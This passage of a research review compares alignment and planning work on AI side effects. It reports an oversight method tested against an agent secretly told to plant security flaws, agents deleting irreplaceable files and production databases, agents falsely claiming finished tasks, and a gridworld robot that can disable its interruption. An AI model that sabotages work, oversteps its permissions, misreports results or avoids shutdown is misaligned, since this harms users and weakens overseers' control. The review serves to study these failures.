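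The result depends on the penalty treating foreseen disturbances as harm. Better prediction could instead help an agent distinguish a broken vase from moving air, but only if the impact measure gives them very different weights. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a highly capable predictor needs an equally intelligent impact measure.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that existing impact measures work only in relatively simple environments, such as grid worlds, because they require the agent to observe the state. It favors regulating agents by how extensively they operate on their own, which requires less knowledge of their surroundings. The paper predates the first serious attempt to use an AUP-like penalty with language-model agents.

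### A penalty adjusted after each failure

William Overman and Mohsen Bayati published that attempt, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, in May 2026. Their method applies the penalty outside the agent, when a separate rule chooses among the agent's proposals, so it doesn't depend on training a low-impact motive into the agent. It also adjusts $\lambda$ automatically:

1. A strong agent proposes several actions, and each receives a score $U$ for usefulness. One of the options is a cautious baseline, $a_0$.
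2. Several weaker AI systems, the overseers, also score each proposal. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for a proposal and for the baseline: $\Delta(a)=\sum_i|q_i(a)-q_i(a_0)|$.
3. The rule selects the proposal with the highest $U-\lambda\Delta$.
4. After each choice, the rule updates the weight to $\lambda+\eta(\ell-\alpha)$. Here $\ell$ is 1 if the choice proved harmful and 0 if it didn't, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm that the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment.

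The penalty has the same form as AUP's, but it compares reviewers' opinions, while AUP compares what the agent could achieve after acting with what it could achieve after waiting. It is much easier to compute because it doesn't need a model of the environment. Like AUP's penalty, it is symmetric, so a proposal that reviewers rate far above the baseline incurs the same penalty as one they rate equally far below it.

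Overman and Bayati prove that the number of harmful choices in the first $T$ is at most

$$\alpha T+\frac{\bar\lambda-\lambda_0}{\eta}+1$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the rule always choose the baseline. The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the situations. It requires a harmless baseline, overseers whose scores distinguish every other action from it, and accurate reports of harm. If the reports arrive up to $D$ choices late, the bound rises by $D$.

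The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, with low, medium and high effort. Half the time, on average, they secretly told the agent to hide a security flaw in the high-effort patch. The other two patches were always honest, and the low-effort one served as the baseline. Ten overseers based on a weaker model each saw the patch and four randomly chosen files.

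| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Calibrated, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Calibrated, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the high-effort patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, which is an advance on setting $\lambda$ by hand. In another test, the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. The method kept the rate of harm within about 2 percentage points of the target, while the rate under a majority vote with an adjustable threshold rose far above it.

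However, the rule gave up most of the possible improvement to achieve this safety. With a 5% target, it solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than the baseline, out of a possible 17. Always choosing the medium-effort patch would also have avoided every planted flaw, but the main results don't show how many problems that would have solved.

The trade-off was milder in a second test, which used text-based adventure games with moral choices. In one game, a 15% target reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no clear loss of reward. A 5% target reduced them to 6.2%, but the average reward fell from 54.0 to 39.5.

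Neither test is about side effects in the usual sense. In the coding test, the harm was sabotage that the researchers had requested, so the results are better evidence about restraining a disloyal agent than about preventing accidental damage.

The method also stays calibrated only if failures occur. In the coding test, $\eta$ was 0.3, so with a 5% target, each harmful choice raises $\lambda$ by $0.3\times0.95=0.285$ and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless choices cancel the effect of one failure, and the rule keeps relaxing until another failure occurs. Even with a target of zero, the bound allows several failures if $\lambda$ starts low. Overman and Bayati say that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes and should be combined with monitoring of individual actions. So although this penalty came from alignment research, it suits the kind of harms that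 the planning survey addresses, which people can survive and report.

### Unrequested changes by current agents

Tests of language-model agents measure how often a capable system exceeds its instructions when nobody has told it to cause harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* gives each office task an explicit list of permitted changes and counts every successful change outside that list. The agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in about half of those runs the changes affected somebody outside the workspace.

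Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. But this includes ambiguous requests, which automatically count as successes because they have no goal to meet. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the share was 4.1% of successful runs. The benchmark records whether the agent had permission, not how much harm it did, so a needless comment on a ticket counts the same as a cancelled series of meetings.

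Models that were better at the task did not reliably make fewer unauthorized changes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.5 each met the goal in 85.6% of runs, but Gemini made unauthorized changes in 5.5% and MiniMax in 18.4%. Every model had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the more capable models did not consistently ask more often.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding products in 500 scenarios, with about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files and an old file with the only copy of some passwords. Three of the four products deleted the password file. An agent that does this can still complete the task and pass an ordinary test of success, even though nobody can restore the passwords.

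The rate of unauthorized actions depended heavily on the software around the model. A product that asks before continuing took such actions in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the three more permissive products. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products. Qu and colleagues chose scenarios that separate cautious from careless behavior, so these rates don't estimate how often damage occurs in ordinary use. But they support the planning community's emphasis on human involvement, since a pause for approval can limit the damage without requiring a measure of impact.

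Evidence from ordinary use suggests that most damage is local. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzes 20,574 real coding sessions. In 10.2% of the misalignment episodes, the agent overreached on its own initiative, for example by treating a developer's question as permission to change the code. Of all 1,372 episodes that damaged a system, 75.8% affected the code or task at hand, and only 3.6% affected anything external. The planning survey similarly describes moderate harm as common and severe harm as rare. The proportions provide little evidence about more capable agents, or about how bad the rare cases could be.

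### What testing before release can miss

Telling an agent what it is authorized to do can hide the behavior a test is meant to detect. Qu and colleagues ran the same scenarios with and without a statement of what the user had authorized. Anthropic's Claude Code took no unauthorized actions with the statement, but the rate was 17.1% without it. A developer who tested only with the statement would have concluded that the product was safe, although users rarely list everything an agent must leave alone.

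Many other tests differ from real use. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks and found that 34 use isolated test environments with simulated or tightly controlled tools, while only five use real tools in isolated containers or live systems. The more realistic benchmarks tend to report more unsafe behavior. Only six of the 40 examine tendencies such as resisting shutdown, which matter most if a powerful agent could stop people from correcting it.

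The benchmarks may also differ in which models they rank as safest. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four of them, and the agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), which is no evidence of agreement. Since the four benchmarks cover different risks, a model could do well on one and badly on another even if both tests are sound. But a good result on a single benchmark is weak evidence that developers have tested a system for catastrophic failure.

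In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands, and let 20 researchers interact with them for two weeks. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its entire email program without properly checking whether the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed they had not. Such false reports would undermine any method that relies on the agent's own account of the harm it has done, including the calibration of $\lambda$. Many of the researchers were deliberately trying to make the agents fail, so the study can't be used to estimate how often these failures happen.

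Agents have also caused serious losses outside experiments. Qu and colleagues cite a coding agent on the Replit platform that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and an agent in the Cursor programming tool that erased a company's production database in 2026, along with a backup stored on the same volume. Both agents were already in use, so if losing a production database counts as a catastrophe, these cases are evidence against the assumption that developers generally catch catastrophic failures before release.

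These incidents don't show that an impact penalty would have prevented the losses. For a penalty to work, the agent would have needed to know that there was no other copy of the data, just as the agent tidying the folder would have needed to know this about the passwords. The Cursor agent was also carrying out a migration, which is supposed to change a great deal of data, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the erasure might have prevented the migration too. Requiring confirmation before deletion, or keeping a backup the agent couldn't access, would have been a simpler safeguard.

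## Who cites whom

Planning researchers cite alignment work widely, while most alignment papers on side effects cite one planning paper or none. Citations are only a rough guide to what researchers have read, but these suggest that planning researchers know the alignment work. A mutual lack of familiarity may therefore not explain why the two communities differ so much.

### A count of eight papers

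The table below covers eight prominent papers from 2019 to 2026, chosen because each states one community's position or introduces one of its methods. They are not a random sample. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* counts as a planning paper because of its method and venue, although it takes the third view.

The table shows which works each paper cites from a fixed list of the other community's research on side effects. The alignment list has eight works: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, and the papers that introduced inverse reward design, relative reachability, preferences inferred from a room, attainable utility preservation (AUP), its extension to complex environments, and the future-task reward. The planning list has six: the two querying papers by Zhang and colleagues, the 2019 paper on reduced models, the slack method, the planning survey, and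 environment shaping.

The count is based on the full reference lists of six of the eight papers, the introduction of the 2019 planning paper, and the related work and background sections of the 2026 paper.

| Citing paper | Community | Kind | Works cited from the other community's list | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019 | Planning | Method | *Concrete Problems*, inverse reward design | 2 |
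| Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2020 survey | Planning | Review | All except *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* | 7 |
| Klassen and colleagues, 2022 | Planning | Method | *Concrete Problems*, relative reachability, AUP, future-task reward | 4 |
| Turner and colleagues, 2019 | Alignment | Method | First querying paper | 1 |
| *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, 2020 | Alignment | Method | First querying paper | 1 |
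| Lindner and colleagues, 2021 | Alignment | Review | Both querying papers, slack method, survey | 4 |
| Turner and colleagues, 2022 | Alignment | Method | None | 0 |
| *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, 2026 | Alignment | Method | None | 0 |

How much a paper cites the other community depends on the kind of paper as well as the community it comes from. The two reviews cite the other community's work at nearly the same rate. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite seven of the eight alignment works, and Lindner and colleagues cite four of the five planning works on the list that date from 2020 or earlier. The difference between the communities is mostly in the papers that propose a method. Klassen and colleagues cite four alignment works, while no alignment paper that proposes a method cites more than one planning work.

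Timing explains part of this difference. When Turner and colleagues introduced AUP in 2019, planning research on side effects had barely begun, and they could have cited little besides the first querying paper. When Krakovna and colleagues published the future-task reward in October 2020, they could have cited five planning works, but three of those had come out that same year, and they may not have seen those three in time.

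The 2022 paper on the delayed specification game cites none of the six planning works. Timing can't explain this, because all six were available by then. The first querying paper was especially relevant, because its agent can ask a person, while the agent in the game can only wait. However, Turner and colleagues list only 15 references, and Turner or Krakovna wrote or co-wrote eight of them. They also leave out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the alignment community's own starting point. With a list this short, the lack of planning papers is weak evidence that they overlooked planning research in particular.

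There is even less evidence from after 2022, and the two papers considered here are both from 2026. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, all ten works that Overman and Bayati name when discussing side effects come from alignment research. They criticize AUP for having no principled way to choose the penalty's weight, but they don't mention that planning researchers had worked out how to calculate a slack, which sets a similar trade-off. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* discusses both AUP and the slack method. Only one of the two papers discusses side-effects work from both fields, so they can't show whether the earlier pattern has continued.

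### Limits of a hand count

A count like this can show that certain authors knew of certain works. For example, Turner and colleagues cited a planning paper within about a year of its publication, so the two communities were not completely unaware of each other.

The table can't show how often the two communities cite each other in general, because one paper can change the result. Without the review by Lindner and colleagues, the alignment papers in the table would cite only one planning work between them. The totals for the two communities also aren't directly comparable, because the lists differ in length and their works appeared at different times.

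A missing citation also doesn't show that an author was unaware of a work. Klassen and colleagues discuss a 2017 planning paper by Freedman and Zilberstein on "independent interaction", in which one agent should reach its own goal without stopping another from finishing its task. This is close to the idea of a goal side effect. Zilberstein also co-wrote the planning survey, yet it doesn't cite the 2017 paper. He and his co-authors may have thought the paper belonged to a different topic, or may have lacked space for it. Either reason could also explain why an alignment paper doesn't cite a planning paper.

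Different versions of a paper can have different reference lists, too. The planning survey dates from August 2020, but its current version cites papers from 2021, so some of its references must be later additions. The count for AUP uses the 2019 version, and the version published in 2020 may cite other works.

A more reliable study would start with every paper on side effects that cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* or the first querying paper. Two people would assign each paper to a community without seeing its references. They would then compare the works each paper cites with those available when it was finished, counting reviews separately from method papers. The study could then estimate how much of the difference between the communities remains after allowing for timing and the kind of paper.

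### How each side describes the other

In their planning survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues examine alignment research closely. They compare ten methods, six of them from alignment research, by the side effects each can handle. The comparison covers seven properties, including how severe the side effects are, whether they can be reversed, and whether the agent can observe them.

The comparison in the survey by Saisubramanian and two colleagues doesn't favor their own method. The survey lists restrictions on relative reachability for only two of the seven properties: the agent must be able to observe the side effects, and the side effects must not prevent it from completing its task. The slack method, which the same three researchers developed, has restrictions on five. The comparison therefore doesn't seem intended to dismiss the other community's methods.

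Some of their summaries, though, are too brief to show what alignment researchers were arguing about. The survey describes the future-task reward as a way to reduce "interference with future tasks", but alignment researchers use "interference" in a different sense, as in the sushi test. The survey doesn't mention the reference agent that Krakovna and colleagues added to prevent that kind of interference.

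Klassen and colleagues write that three methods from alignment research, relative reachability, AUP and the future-task reward, inspired their work "at a high level" and are closer to it than the planning methods that use human feedback. Amodei and colleagues had called it "very naive" to penalize distance from the starting state. Klassen and colleagues reply that the problem with this penalty is less serious in classical planning, where only the agent changes the world.

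Klassen and colleagues also credit *Reframing Impact*, a series of essays Turner published on LessWrong in 2019, with an earlier discussion of the idea of considering what other agents can attain. The essays contained only an informal version of the idea.

In the earliest planning paper in the table, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein take the term "negative side effects" from Amodei and colleagues and apply it to a robot that has to stop and replan in a dangerous place. They then mention one method from each community, inverse reward design for misspecified rewards and the first querying paper's method for incomplete models. In 2019, at least, they presented the two as parts of one research problem.

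The alignment papers discuss planning research more briefly, and some of their descriptions are inaccurate. Turner and colleagues describe the first querying paper as a "whitelisted constraint scheme" and object that a designer may not be able to specify all the relevant constraints. This is slightly unfair to Zhang and colleagues, whose agent locks doubtful features by default, although somebody still has to provide the list of features.

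Krakovna and colleagues object to the need for such a list, but in the same sentence they raise the same objection to a method from alignment research, by Shah and colleagues. They are therefore criticizing a kind of method rather than the planning research community.

In the same paper, Krakovna and colleagues write that it is unclear how well an agent can learn from human oversight to avoid side effects, and they expect this to depend on how varied the situations are and how well the agent generalizes. They don't cite the paper on the slack method, from the same year, which reports simulated tests of this question with several kinds of human feedback. This omission is more telling because the tests would have given them some early evidence, though only from small grids.

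Lindner and colleagues engage most with planning research. They summarize the slack method correctly, point readers to the planning survey for a broader overview, and draw on the first querying paper when they propose that an agent could ask people which side effects they mind. They make one small mistake when they say that the querying agent asks "maximally informative" questions. It chooses questions to minimize regret, and a question could reveal a lot about the user's preferences without helping the agent if no good route depended on the answer.

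Schimpf and Fluri, for example, mention environment shaping in passing as one approach to side effects, but analyze only the three main impact penalties.

Two planning papers test methods from alignment research. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein tested an altered version of relative reachability in 2022, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested an agent based on the future-task method. None of the alignment papers in the table tests a planning method. This difference is probably more important than the number of citations, because readers learn little about which method works better from a sentence in a related-work section.

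### Shared colleagues and separate funders

The two communities were professionally close, and researchers from both have worked at Oregon State University. Turner and Tadepalli were there when they introduced AUP, and Saxena and Tadepalli were there when they worked with Turner on the delayed specification game. Saisubramanian wrote the planning survey at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and later joined Oregon State, too late for her move to influence the 2019 paper on AUP.

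An earlier connection appears in that paper's acknowledgements, where Turner and colleagues thank Thomas Dietterich and Alan Fern for their feedback. The planning survey cites an article by Dietterich to support its central claim, that agents often reason with models that leave out relevant details. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein cite Fern's research on planning with simplified models, the technique whose side effects they study. Since at least two people who commented on the AUP paper had done research that planning authors built on, a lack of contact can't fully explain why the communities took different approaches.

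Most of the feedback on the alignment papers came from other alignment researchers. Turner and colleagues thank Krakovna, and a year later Krakovna and colleagues thank Turner, Stuart Armstrong and Rohin Shah. Both groups thank Matthew Rahtz. The acknowledgments in the 2022 paper include Shah and Michael Dennis. None of the three papers' acknowledgments include an author of the planning papers on side effects. People who comment on a draft often suggest missing references, so seeking feedback mostly from other alignment researchers may have helped keep planning papers out of their reference lists.

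The communities have also presented work at the same events. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence hosted the first querying paper, relative reachability and, at a workshop in 2021, an early version of the planning work by Klassen and McIlraith. In the same year, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues presented their work on considerate agents at a workshop at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that had published the future-task paper in 2020.

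Their funding was more clearly separate. Among the six papers with a full reference list in the count, no funder supported work on both sides:

| Paper | Support named by the authors |
|---|---|
| Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2020 survey | Semiconductor Research Corporation |
| Klassen and colleagues, 2022 | Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada, Canada CIFAR AI Chairs Program, Microsoft Research |
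| Turner and colleagues, 2019 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |
| *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, 2020 | None named; all the authors worked at DeepMind |
| Lindner and colleagues, 2021 | Swiss National Science Foundation |
| Turner and colleagues, 2022 | None named |

The only overlap is within planning research, where Microsoft Research helped fund Klassen and colleagues and employed Ece Kamar, who co-wrote the planning survey.

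The two communities have separate funders, which fits their different motives. An organization concerned with existential risk and one concerned with semiconductors probably have different reasons to pay for research on side effects. But funding doesn't closely match how much planning work alignment papers cite. Lindner and colleagues, who had support from a general science funder, cite the most planning work of any alignment paper in the table. Krakovna and colleagues, who were at a company, cite the same amount as Turner and colleagues, who had money from two organizations focused on AI safety and existential risk.

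## Ideas that crossed and ideas that did not

An author can cite a work without using its ideas. The frame problem entered alignment research through a few sentences in two papers, and its meaning changed in the process. Alignment reviews mention the slack method, but alignment researchers have not built on it.

### The frame problem as a question about rewards

The original frame problem, named by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, concerns what an action leaves unchanged. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, by Shah and colleagues, cites them and applies the problem to rewards. It compares the problem with one in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, where engineers must also specify the many quantities that the program must not change. Designers of reward functions usually describe the task but may forget to include what the agent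 should not do. Shah and colleagues call these missing parts the frame properties, and their method aims partly to infer them automatically.

Lindner and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues with this observation and also cite McCarthy and Hayes. They use it to explain why the environment reward is hard to write, but they make up for what the reward omits by penalizing change instead of inferring preferences from the state of the room. They write that a designer has to "make a prediction about what is supposed to change", which mixes the old problem with the new one. The agent's model predicts what will change, while its objective specifies what is supposed to change.

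The planners' solution has a counterpart in alignment research too. In STRIPS, every fact persists unless an action's lists mention it. An impact penalty turns this default into a preference that the agent leave everything alone unless its task requires a change. The default works less well as a preference because the exceptions include every change that people would welcome, and nobody can list those, whereas a designer can usually list the effects of an action in STRIPS. A preference against change also competes with the task, so somebody has to choose its weight, while assuming persistence involves no such tradeoff.

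In the planning survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues name two related problems from the same literature among the reasons why an agent's model is incomplete. The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs to work, and the ramification problem is the difficulty of listing all its indirect effects. Each community thus took from classical AI the problems that fit its own explanation of side effects.

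### "Do no harm" in a planner

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to make a planner obey a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their examples, a robot repairs a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. They observed that "not all ways of satisfying a human order are equally good", which is close to the problem that Amodei and colleagues described 22 years later.

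Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function that ranks all outcomes, but a planner might then have to examine every plan to find the best one. They chose two simpler kinds of condition instead. A *dont-disturb* condition $C$ protects certain facts throughout the plan. If $W_0$ is the initial state and $W_j$ the state after the $j$th action, then for every $j$

$$W_0\models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; W_j\models C\theta$$

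Here $\theta$ replaces the variables in $C$ with particular objects, and $\models$ means the condition is true in that state. One such condition requires every file to exist or have a copy on tape. The agent doesn't have to repair violations present at the start, so it can satisfy any set of these conditions by doing nothing.

Before adding an action to its plan, the planner checks whether any effect of the action could violate a condition. If so, it has four possible responses:

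| Response | What the planner does | When it considers deleting a paper with no copy on tape |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Accepts the effect because it was already true at the start | Impossible, since the file exists |
| Confront | Prevents the circumstances in which the action has this effect | Impossible, since deletion always has this effect |
| Evade | Adds steps that keep the condition true | Copies the file to tape first |
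| Refuse | Leaves out the action and looks for another plan | Keeps the file and looks for space elsewhere |

If the agent can free the space only by destroying valuable files, it should refuse the command.

A *restore* condition is weaker, because it has to hold only at the end of the plan and the goal overrides it. For example, an agent may decompress old mail files to search them, as long as it compresses them again afterwards. The planner first finds a safe plan for its goal and then adds steps to clean up, abandoning any clean-up goal that it can't achieve. It may therefore commit to a plan that leaves a permanent mess when another plan would have left none. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, partly, they believe, because most actions in kitchens and file systems are reversible.

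Weld and Etzioni's agent puts safety before its orders and its orders before tidiness. It can refuse to delete a thesis but still leave a drawer open if its task requires it. The slack method puts the task first, while an impact penalty puts everything on one scale.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* dismisses this approach in one sentence. It cites Weld and Etzioni as an example of explicitly specifying safety constraints, which it calls "labor-intensive and brittle" and unlikely to generalize, and it argues for a general heuristic against side effects instead. The paper offers no supporting experiment, but this is a fair criticism of the *dont-disturb* conditions, because someone has to think of backups in order to protect them, and a rule about files won't protect a vase.

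It is less fair to the 1994 formal language, which could already express a general rule against change. A single condition with a variable can cover every file on a computer, and a designer could write a *restore* condition for every fact and its opposite without thinking about particular hazards. A plan that satisfied all of these restore conditions would have no fluent side effects as Klassen and colleagues later defined them. But the planner had no good way to choose when it couldn't satisfy all the conditions. It abandoned clean-up goals one at a time, whereas the fluent-preserving planner finds the plan with the fewest changes.

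Weld and Etzioni were also modest about their proposal. They assumed a static world, complete information, and action descriptions that list every effect. The last assumption avoids the ramification problem. If the description of a command omits one of its effects, the planner can't check that effect for harm. They also asked whether the conditions they proposed were the right way to represent harm.

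Weld and Etzioni's paper seems to have had little influence on the planning research discussed here. Two of the main planning papers, the planning survey and *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, don't cite it, although Weld and Etzioni (2009) republished it in the collection *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems*. An alignment paper did cite it, in order to reject it.

### What planning borrowed from alignment

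Klassen and colleagues describe their 2022 paper as introducing the side-effect problem to the symbolic planning community. Weld and Etzioni had presented much of the same problem at the same conference, AAAI, 28 years earlier. Klassen and colleagues took their statement of the problem from Amodei and colleagues, whom they quote and credit, but replaced the incomplete reward function with an incomplete goal. This made side effects easy to define precisely, because a planner can compare the facts before and after a plan with the facts in the goal.

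In their position paper on learned models, Klassen and colleagues give two reasons for studying side effects in symbolic planning. The restricted setting may allow more efficient algorithms, and researchers may find it easier to develop an idea there before generalizing it.

The other major idea that planning research took from alignment research is preserving abilities, which Klassen and colleagues credit to relative reachability, attainable utility preservation (AUP) and the future-task reward. They changed the idea to count the abilities of other agents. Turner and colleagues had considered other agents when they designed AUP, but only as part of the environment. They wanted their baseline to account for people's responses to the agent, but their penalty didn't measure what those people could still achieve.

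The connection is close enough to write down. Let each pair $h$ of a possible goal and an agent have weight $w_h$, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose that an agent earns 1 for reaching its goal and that there is neither chance nor discounting. The value $V_h(s)$ is then 1 if the agent can reach the goal from state $s$ and 0 if it can't. For a plan that ends in $s$, the goal side-effect score is

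$$\sum_h w_h\bigl(1-V_h(s)\bigr)=1-\sum_h w_h V_h(s)$$

Minimizing this score is the same as maximizing the weighted average of $V_h(s)$, which the simplest future-task reward also adds to the agent's own reward. The future-task method calculates $V_h$ from what the acting agent can do, while the planning method uses what the agent in each pair can do. Klassen and colleagues allow the acting agent to be one of those agents, so the planning method includes the older idea as a special case.

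*Be Considerate*, which carries the extension into reinforcement learning, proves a similar result for its own reward. Without discounting, the simplest future-task reward is a special case of the considerate agent's reward. With discounting, the two differ because the future-task agent receives part of its bonus at every step, to reflect the chance that its current task will end. In a deterministic world, the version of the considerate reward that gives no credit for improvements also matches a future-task reward, but only if the future-task reward uses the starting state as its baseline, whereas Krakovna and colleagues used the inaction baseline.

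An appendix to *Be Considerate* contains a variant closer to the planning idea of policy side effects. The agent tries to preserve other agents' ability to use skills they already have. In the test, it collects a package from a mailroom and must leave the key in one of three places. Five other agents may need the key, but some can't enter every room. When the agent gives their needs a weight of 1, it leaves the key in the nearest room, where two of the five can get it. With a weight of 5, it chooses a room that four can enter, and with a weight of 25, it takes the key to the common area, which all five can enter.

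Klassen and colleagues describe this research as bringing an idea from planning to reinforcement learning, but the history is more complicated. *Be Considerate* appeared in June 2021, before the final planning paper, and Klassen and McIlraith worked on both. Turner had already suggested the idea informally in 2019, as they acknowledge. *Be Considerate* also cites a 2019 method by Bussmann and colleagues in which an agent gives weight to another agent's rewards, which it estimates as if it were in the other's position. Bussmann and colleagues presented the method at the same safety workshop as relative reachability. The planning researchers added exact definitions of side effects on other agents and a way to compute plans that avoid them.

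### Why other ideas did not cross

A few papers can't prove that an idea never crossed, and each of the following candidates has at least a partial counterexample.

Some alignment researchers are familiar with **slack**. Lindner and colleagues summarize the method but don't develop it. Krakovna and colleagues did something similar when they tuned their approximate future-task agent to keep at least 90% of the task reward, which in effect allows a slack of 10%.

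The kind of system each community has in mind explains this better than a difference in formalisms. Both methods use Markov decision processes, and the planning survey describes relative reachability as a way to combine two objectives with a weight. Slack puts the task first, so it doesn't suit the catastrophic harm that concerns many alignment researchers. They could still use it to choose weights for milder harms, because a designer may find it easier to say how much delay is acceptable than to choose a value for $\lambda$.

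**The debate about baselines** only partly reached planning research. The survey notes that results depend on the choice of baseline. Klassen and colleagues explain why using the starting state as the baseline causes fewer problems in classical planning, and *Be Considerate* leaves other baselines to future work. None of the three discusses offsetting, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* had already described in 2017.

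The formalism explains part of this omission. In classical planning the goal has to be true at the end, so a robot whose goal is to have the vase off the belt can't put it back. A reinforcement learning agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back. But a planner can still undo a consequence that the goal doesn't mention. For example, if a robot has to open the curtains and has a *restore* condition for the darkness of the room, it could open the curtains and then lower a blind.

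This explanation doesn't cover *Be Considerate*, which uses reinforcement learning, but its approach may make the debate over baselines less necessary. If the vase's owner values an intact vase, a considerate agent has no reason to put it back on the belt, and it has a reason to close the front door before the wind knocks over a vase inside. An agent that knows what people value can get both cases right, which neither of the two standard inaction baselines can do. *Be Considerate* doesn't test either example, and an agent would still have to learn those values.

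Interference, the other problem in the debate about baselines, also has an earlier counterpart in planning research. Weld and Etzioni considered an agent that enforces its conditions on everyone, and expected users to find it "extremely annoying". Such an agent might undo changes other people want, or tidy up while they are still working.

**Environment shaping** also appeared earlier in planning research. Weld and Etzioni cite a 1992 paper by Hammond, Converse and Grass on how people make their surroundings easier to keep in order. They give dishwashers and reversible computer commands as examples.

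Shaping hardly appears in the alignment papers discussed here, apart from the passing mention by Schimpf and Fluri, and the test problems are probably one reason. A researcher puts an obstacle in a grid to test whether the agent avoids damaging it, so moving the obstacle would defeat the purpose. In the side-effects grid of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent loses 5 points for leaving a box against a wall and 10 for leaving it in a corner. These penalties count only toward a score hidden from the agent, and nobody may rearrange the room. Shaping also usually requires predictions, which would be harder to make for a more capable agent. But a backup that the agent can't reach is also a form of shaping, and it doesn't depend on detailed predictions.

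**Concern with shutdown** is largely absent from the planning papers. In another grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a robot has to pass through a cell where it has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. It can take a longer route to press a button that disables the interruption. The designers want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, but an ordinary reward gives the robot a reason to press the button.

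The nearest counterpart to the off-switch problem in *Be Considerate* is an agent that might never finish its task, because finishing would bring a penalty for harm to others. That problem is about timing and doesn't involve anyone trying to switch the agent off. Classical planning can't represent an unexpected interruption, since it assumes that nobody else acts. A Markov decision process can, so the kinds of systems researchers have in mind better explain why the rest of planning research hasn't taken up the off-switch problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* chose its problems with very powerful agents in mind, while a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't usually model its owner switching it off.

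Both communities are interested in **reversible actions**, but they seem to have come to the topic separately. *AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests letting agents learn which actions are reversible and discouraging irreversible ones. It cites Weld and Etzioni for their constraints but doesn't mention that their clean-up method relies on reversible actions. Turner et al. and Lindner et al. cite machine-learning papers when they discuss earlier research on reversibility.

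The planning survey has a broader idea of reversibility than relative reachability does. Saisubramanian and colleagues count a mark on a wall as reversible if somebody can repaint the wall, even if the robot can't. They also suggest that one robot might undo another's side effects. Relative reachability considers only what the robot can do, so if the robot can't paint, the measure treats the mark as permanent, like a broken vase. Alignment researchers could correct this by including the owner's actions when they calculate which states remain reachable. The robot would then need to know what its owner can repair, and the penalty would still have to account for the owner's time and effort.
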